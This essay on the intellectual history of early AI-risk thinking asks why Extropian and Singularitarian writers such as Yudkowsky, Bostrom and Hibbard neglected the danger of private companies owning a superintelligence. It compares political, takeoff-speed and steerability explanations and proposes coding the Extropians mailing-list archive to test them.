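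Their paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, blamed money more directly. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes their claim that the "power, wealth, and ideology of a small cohort of industrialists" seem to limit what computer scientists can publish. The Singularity Institute also needed rich supporters. But if donors' money were the main cause, concern about companies should have faded as donations grew. Open Philanthropy, a foundation built on a Facebook fortune, has put more than $300 million into AI safety since 2015, and in those years writers on AI risk began to describe chief executives as possible dictators.

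### Historians of transhumanism

The closest work on the Extropians' politics is *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), by the political theorists Bell and Taillandier. They read the published writings of leading transhumanists from the 1920s onwards and used the Extropians list's archive. They found that most Extropians wanted private contracts to replace the state completely, including its police and armies. Max More criticised even libertarian parties, because he distrusted all formal political organisations. This supports the first part of the charge. So does a more hostile account, Philosophy for Life's *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, which reports that Extropians called the Food and Drug Administration their "greatest enemy".

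Bell and Taillandier also found a possible reason for the neglect of companies. Max More thought, much as Ayn Rand did, that economic success reflected moral superiority, and anyone who believes that has little reason to monitor successful companies. But Bell and Taillandier do not connect this belief to anyone's plans for AI, and they describe Nick Bostrom as moving away from it. In 1998 Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views. By 2002 he was arguing that preventing human extinction could justify violating a country's sovereignty. The libertarian explanation therefore fits Bostrom poorly, and he was one of the two most important early writers on AI risk.

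"Libertarian" may also be too simple a label for transhumanists' beliefs. Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, studied mostly American projects in cryonics, nanotechnology and superintelligence. She found three partly conflicting liberal ideas of what would shape the future: the freedom of individuals to remake themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational combination of everyone's interests over the long term. Only the second is about markets, and Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which would have combined people's wishes without a market, sounds much more like the third.

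### The Principle of Globalism

Yudkowsky had his own reason for caring little about who owned the AI. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, under the heading "Globalism", he called it a mistake to think that the first group to develop the key technology would control the universe. He thought a superintelligence would be so much more powerful than people that it would affect them all in the same way, and their ideological differences "wouldn't raise a blip". He compared its effect to a tidal wave washing across a pond. He also thought that a Friendly AI would respect everybody's choices if it respected anybody's.

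By this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether Microsoft or the Pentagon builds the AI. He called this a personal opinion and conceded that the first group might "win all the marbles", in which case a true Singularitarian would have to be willing to let another Singularitarian win. He wrote that anyone who wanted a private Singularity was not a Singularitarian, which excludes selfish people from the movement but does not stop them from building an AI.

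In a message of 23 May 2003, which Bill Hibbard quoted, Ben Goertzel wrote that the "most key point" in Hibbard's quarrel with the institute was whether people expected a hard or a soft takeoff. In a hard takeoff, an AI improves itself too fast for society to respond, while in a soft one progress is gradual enough for regulation and peer review. Goertzel expected something in between, which he did not find very reassuring.

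Hibbard largely accepted this diagnosis. He expected a long soft takeoff because he thought machines still had to connect words with experience. A machine could not reason intelligently about horses, for example, until it had linked the word to how horses look, sound, smell and feel. Even then it would need years to learn good judgement. He agreed that if the Singularity came too quickly for the public to react, worrying about regulation was pointless. Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard that he was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", his term for a hard takeoff. Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), still treated a hard takeoff as one of the institute's main premises and rejected the argument built on it.

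Speed explains the disagreement about regulation well, since a government needs time to pass and enforce a law, but it explains the disagreement about owners less well. If every project's abilities double every *d* months, a project that is *L* months ahead of its nearest rival is 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a six-month lead, that is only about 1.4 times if abilities double every year, but 2²⁶, or about 67 million, times if they double every week.

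A hard takeoff makes the owner far more powerful, as long as the AI does what the owner wants. Yudkowsky's conclusion that the owner hardly matters therefore also depended on his belief that nobody could make a superintelligence serve selfish ends. Bostrom took sudden leaps seriously but did not share that belief, and in 2002 he warned that a superintelligence might carry out its owners' peculiar wishes. The founders of OpenAI later feared a dictatorship for much the same reason.

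### The fears of 2000

A simpler explanation is that there were no large AI companies to examine. DeepMind was founded in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015. There were smaller private projects, such as Douglas Lenat's company Cycorp, which was trying to give computers common sense, and Webmind, an AI company that Goertzel ran until it failed in 2001. Neither looked likely to take over the world, so the danger from private developers was easy to overlook.

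It was possible to foresee the risk from private developers, though. Hibbard worked it out in 2003 from the price of large computers. In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, blamed the competitive pressures of global capitalism for driving dangerous technologies forward. Joy was more worried about what companies would release than about a company ruling everyone. Even so, he had roughly the same information as the Extropians and paid more attention to commerce, as the political explanation would predict.

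Nanotechnology also drew attention away from private developers. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote that sooner or later somebody would create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that humanity could choose only which came first. He expected rogue states and terrorists, among others, to misuse nanotechnology. Although this was partly a fear of states, a Pentagon official could have shared it, and it was quite different from the cypherpunks' fear that their own government would read their e-mail.

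If this explanation is right, a private company should have received more attention when it might build the superweapon. Zyvex did when Yudkowsky remarked about letting it conquer the world. He seems to have cared more about whether the conqueror was good than whether it was private, since he said much the same about nuclear weapons, where the good side was a government. So the remark may not reflect libertarian trust in private companies, though it looks that way. He also thought too little about how anyone would know whether a conqueror was good.

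### Comparing the explanations

The best direct evidence for the political explanation is in the Principle of Nonsuppression. Yudkowsky explained that, "as with anarchocapitalism", the rule was against being the first to suppress somebody else's technology. Anarcho-capitalists apply the same rule to force, which nobody may use first but anybody may use in self-defence. He took the rule's structure from them as well as its mood, and it put anyone who asked for regulation in the position of an aggressor.

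He did not accept all of that heritage, so it would be odd to call him a simple follower of Rand. Under "Globalism", he described the selfish ethics of some transhumanists as part of an "overreaction of technocapitalist philosophies to the great Communist disaster".

Each explanation makes a different prediction. If politics caused the neglect, people who wanted more government should have worried more about private owners. If an expectation of rapid progress caused it, people who expected gradual progress should have worried more. If the cause was a belief that nobody could steer a superintelligence for selfish ends, people without that belief should have worried more, whatever their politics.

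| Person | View of government | Expected one AI to leap ahead | Thought owners could steer AI for themselves | Feared private owners gaining control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2003 | Opposed regulation | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Yudkowsky, 2026 | Wants states to enforce a treaty | Thinks it possible | No | Hardly |
| Bostrom, 2002 | Wanted states to cooperate | Thought it possible | Yes | Briefly |
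| Hibbard, 2003 | Wanted regulation | Not for decades | Yes | Yes |
| Hanson, on his blog | Distrusts central control | No | Not for long | Hardly |
| Dai, 2019 | Once drawn to crypto-anarchy | His argument did not need it | Yes | Yes |

The belief about steering fits these cases best. Yudkowsky's two rows are especially useful because they compare his earlier and later views. He changed his mind about state power but still thinks mainly about a superintelligence that kills everyone, including its owners. If distrust of government had kept him from seeing the danger from companies, he should have started to worry about corporate rule once that distrust weakened.

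Robin Hanson's position does not fit the explanation from speed well. In Overcoming Bias' *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, he doubted that a small, secretive team would decide the outcome, and expected the whole world economy to speed up instead. If Goertzel's diagnosis were right, that view should have made him more like Hibbard. But Hanson saw little point in trying to coordinate any time soon. He thought competition would eventually produce creatures with values different from ours, and he was fairly relaxed about it. His confidence in competition may have come from his economics, his politics or both.

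Six cases are too few to settle the question, and several of the entries are judgement calls. The belief about steering may also have political causes, since somebody who already trusts private developers will find it easier to believe that none of them could, or would, abuse a superintelligence. In that case politics would still have contributed to the neglect, but indirectly.

Bell and Taillandier provide an earlier comparison in J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, British scientists of the 1920s who wanted to transform the human species as much as any Extropian did, but were socialists. They thought this transformation would require abolishing capitalism, so they did not ignore private owners. They also gave scientists a leading part in deciding humanity's future. If people on the left and the right both trusted scientists this much, libertarian politics are a poor explanation for Yudkowsky's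 trust in engineers, though they better explain why he and other Extropians asked so little about who owned the laboratory.

### What a better test would need

Neither of the two studies that used the archives most directly was designed to test whether the lists' politics caused the neglect of private developers. Bell and Taillandier chose influential thinkers and do not claim to be exhaustive. Craig Jarvis classified forty Cypherpunks by their politics, but he did not classify the list's messages by the danger they described.

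Systematically coding the Extropians archive would help answer this question. Readers would record whether the writer of each message about dangerous technology feared a government, a company, a small group or an accident. They would also record the writer's politics, how fast the writer expected AI to improve, and whether the writer thought an AI's owner could control it. If libertarians mentioned companies less often than other people who agreed with them about the technology, the political explanation would be much stronger. The readers would need a comparison group from outside the list, because the list had few members who were not libertarians.

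About 400 randomly chosen messages about dangerous AI would be enough to estimate how often writers named a government to within 5 percentage points. If one message in fifty was about dangerous AI, readers would have to go through 20,000 messages to find those 400. A language model could now sort all 130,000, with people checking a sample of its work. But a few members wrote a large share of the posts, and 400 messages from twenty people are closer to twenty opinions than to 400. With twenty opinions, the margin of error would be about 22 points.
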